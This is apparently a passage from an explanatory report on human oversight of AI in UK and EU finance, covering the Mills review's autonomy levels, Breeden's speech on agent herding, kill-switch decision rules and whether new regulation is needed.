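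The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Its list of high-risk systems doesn't include trading algorithms. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't require a loan officer to approve each decision. A lender could let software decide and have someone monitor the results.

The awareness requirement is the weakest part of this. In the European Commission's own experiment, oversight by bankers and recruiters did not prevent discrimination. A lender could satisfy its wording with a short course and an on-screen warning. The duty to enable people to detect anomalies gives the lender a reason to do more, such as having an analyst look for patterns across many decisions.

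These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force that July postponed them, the National Law Review reported. The duties for credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027.

### From operator to observer

In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to consider how AI would change financial services for ordinary customers. His remit excluded wholesale markets, according to the FCA's *Mills Review to consider how AI will reshape retail financial services*. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) sets out five levels of autonomy, defined by what the person still has to do.

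| Level | Person's role | Example | Can the Senior Managers Regime cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI summarises a customer's file on request | Yes |
| 2 | Collaborator | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case together | Yes |
| 3 | Consultant | AI recommends loans to small businesses, and underwriters guide the unusual cases | Yes, but people may have to challenge it effectively |
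| 4 | Approver | AI drafts a report of suspicious activity, and an analyst approves it | With more difficulty |
| 5 | Observer | AI chooses how to help struggling customers, and a committee looks at the results | Under strain |

Mills's scale differs from the SAE levels at the top. A car at the highest SAE level needs no human at all, but at Mills's highest level a person still monitors a system that acts by itself, which is much closer to the job of a Level 2 driver. Supervision, the task that people do worst, is therefore their role in the most autonomous systems on Mills's scale.

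The approver is better off because the machine waits for her decision, but the number of requests makes her job difficult. If a hypothetical 400 requests arrive in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each and may well begin to approve them by habit.

Suppose instead that she is an observer. The AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets one in a thousand badly wrong, and she checks 50 at random. Her sample has about a 5% chance of including a bad decision on any given day. Over 20 working days the chance rises to 63%, but by then about 200 customers have suffered, and she still has to recognise the error. Software that looks for unusual patterns would help, but she would then depend on a second machine's alerts to know when to intervene.

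Mills accepts that human oversight can fail when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or trust the output too readily. He thinks firms will have to say not only that a person is "in the loop" but also what she is supposed to do, what she sees, when she can intervene, and how the firm records her challenges and passes them on. Crootof and colleagues similarly demand that regulators say what the human is for.

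Based on these levels, he recommends that the FCA track how far firms have moved towards the approver and observer levels, and clarify what "reasonable steps" means at those levels. He also recommends that firms keep testing systems in use and have controls that detect when a system goes outside its expected bounds. He expects routine, reversible tasks to run without approval and riskier ones to still require it. He would adapt the existing rules rather than replace them, although he thinks some will have to change if systems reach the fifth level.

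Mills separates autonomy from automation, so if a bank replaces an old automatic loan program with an AI one, his scale shows no increase in autonomy, because the person's role is unchanged. But the new program may fail in less predictable ways, and a regulator who tracked only the scale's levels would miss that risk.

### Breeden's speech and what followed

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a conference of central bankers in Portugal on 29 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that existing rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed.

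Seers (2026) reported this as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing framework was enough. Breeden had taken that view in an earlier speech, according to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*. The change is real but cautious, as she asked whether the rules were still sufficient but announced no new ones.

She worried that many AI agents in markets might respond to the same event in the same way and so make a fall worse. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are running experiments in simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They could also use the experiments to explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI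 models cause a meltdown.

The FCA then took a more conservative step, publishing examples of good and poor practice on 19 October without new rules. It had promised these to a parliamentary committee in March, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise. The FCA had found that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, which left staff with no clear way to raise risks when they emerged. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will ask more of firms as they give their systems more autonomy.

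The FCA responded to Mills on the same day. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is taking up six of his seven recommendations and plans a framework for AI agents that will cover their identity, their authority and who is accountable for them. The FCA also said that firms must report significant AI failures and near misses. This may be the most useful part, since the American crash reports leave out near misses.

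### Is a kill switch a handover?

A kill switch sounds like an alternative to relying on an attentive person. If a person has to press it, though, it is a handover with a very simple control. The time it takes to stop a fault has four parts:

time to stop = time to raise an alert + time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out

RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds, and a good kill switch shortens the time needed to stop trading once someone decides to. The time a person takes to recognise the problem can still be long. In Citigroup's accidental sale, selling went on for more than ten minutes before the trader realised that something was wrong, so a perfect switch could have prevented at most the final three and a half minutes of it.

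Deciding is difficult because stopping has a cost too. Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, L the extra loss from letting a fault run while the trader checks, and C the cost of stopping a healthy system. She should stop at once if

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L)

Suppose that one more minute of a fault would cost $600,000 and a needless stop would cost $50,000. A trader should then press the switch whenever the chance of a fault is above about 8%. This rule is right even though most of the stops could be false alarms. But a trader whose manager complains about every false alarm will soon wait for proof, so the firm's policy on using the switch matters at least as much as the switch itself.

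An automatic switch doesn't need a person to notice a problem and decide to act, but someone has to choose its threshold beforehand. A switch that is too sensitive will keep stopping programs that are working properly. If many firms choose similar thresholds, their programs may all stop together, as some did in the Flash Crash, and leave investors with nobody to trade with.

The choice is hardest for a switch that covers a whole market. C is then very large, because no one can trade, and an official would have only minutes to judge whether prices were falling because of faulty AI or bad news. An ordinary circuit breaker avoids that judgement by responding only to the price, but it can't stop only the faulty agents, which would be the purpose of a more selective switch.

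Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests another kind of off switch. An AI agent can't do much at scale without card networks or bank transfers, so withdrawing its access to them would in effect turn it off. This could work even if the agent's owner were unwilling to stop it or couldn't be found. Someone would still have to notice that the agent was misbehaving and be able to tell its payments from a human customer's.

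### Compared with the rules for cars

| | Road | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Must the system reach a safe state unaided? | Yes under the UN rules, if the driver doesn't respond | Only when it hits a preset limit |
| Does anyone measure the supervisor's attention? | Yes, through signs such as hands, eyes and movement | No |
| Who pays when the handover fails? | The driver, keeper, insurer or maker, depending on the country and the level | Usually the firm, for its own trading losses, while others may bear theirs |

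Unlike the UN rules for cars, none of the financial rules above requires a program to stop when nobody answers an alert, so an algorithm may keep running as long as it stays within its limits. A similar rule for finance would be simple in principle. A program would have to stop sending orders if no one acknowledged a serious alert within, say, 30 seconds. But the firm might still hold shares that are losing value.

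Financial regulators require supervisors to be competent and reachable, but assume that they are paying attention. Tracking supervisors' eyes with cameras might not help much, judging by the programmers whose eye movements didn't reliably predict who would find a fault. Firms could instead measure performance directly by recording how long staff take to respond to real and planted alerts.

A trading firm has more reason than a carmaker to care whether the human supervisor can do the job. The firm chooses the program, employs the supervisor and suffers the loss if she fails, whereas a carmaker that sells a Level 2 system leaves much of the risk with a customer who had no say in its design. Financial firms' incentive is incomplete, though, because other investors also lose money when an error moves the market, and a borrower whom software wrongly refuses may never find out.

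The advantage disappears when the supervisor is a customer. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to keep her savings in the best account, and it sends them to a fraudster. She is the observer, in Mills's terms, but she has no risk department and probably wasn't watching. Breeden lists liability for agents' erroneous and fraudulent payments among the issues still to be settled, and the Treasury intends to consult on how payment rules should change. People who act on financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot have no recourse if it is wrong, and The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers realise this.

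### Old rules or new ones

The FCA wants to keep rules that don't mention any technology, partly because AI changes so quickly. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific rules in December 2025 because the technology changes every three to six months, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025). A detailed rule might be out of date before firms had finished complying with it.

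The pre-trade limits themselves provide a better argument, because a maximum order value works the same way whether the order comes from a tired trader, a simple algorithm or an AI agent. A rule for "agentic AI" would first have to define it, and Mills observes that people already apply the word "agentic" to ordinary automation. Firms would have an incentive to move their products to whichever side of that definition had the lighter duties.

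The firms that responded to Mills wanted to keep the existing system, with more clarity about how to apply it. They know the practical difficulties best, but they are also the ones new rules would bind.

The case for new rules is strongest where existing rules depend on a human who is no longer involved. Mills notes that payment rules assume a person approves each payment. A bank cannot use guidance on good oversight to determine whether a customer authorised a purchase that her agent made while she was asleep. Rules that apply to each firm separately also miss risks that arise between firms. If 30 lenders use the same AI model and it starts to assess self-employed people wrongly, those customers will have no other lender to turn to, even if every firm has a responsible manager and a sound process.

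These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Regulators could write handover rules without mentioning AI, for instance by requiring any system that makes irreversible payments to stop when nobody answers a serious alert. Such a rule wouldn't become outdated with each new model. It would suit payments and lending, where a pause mostly causes delay, better than firms that others rely on to be in the market constantly. It would also make firms find out how quickly their staff actually respond, which RTS 6 has never required.
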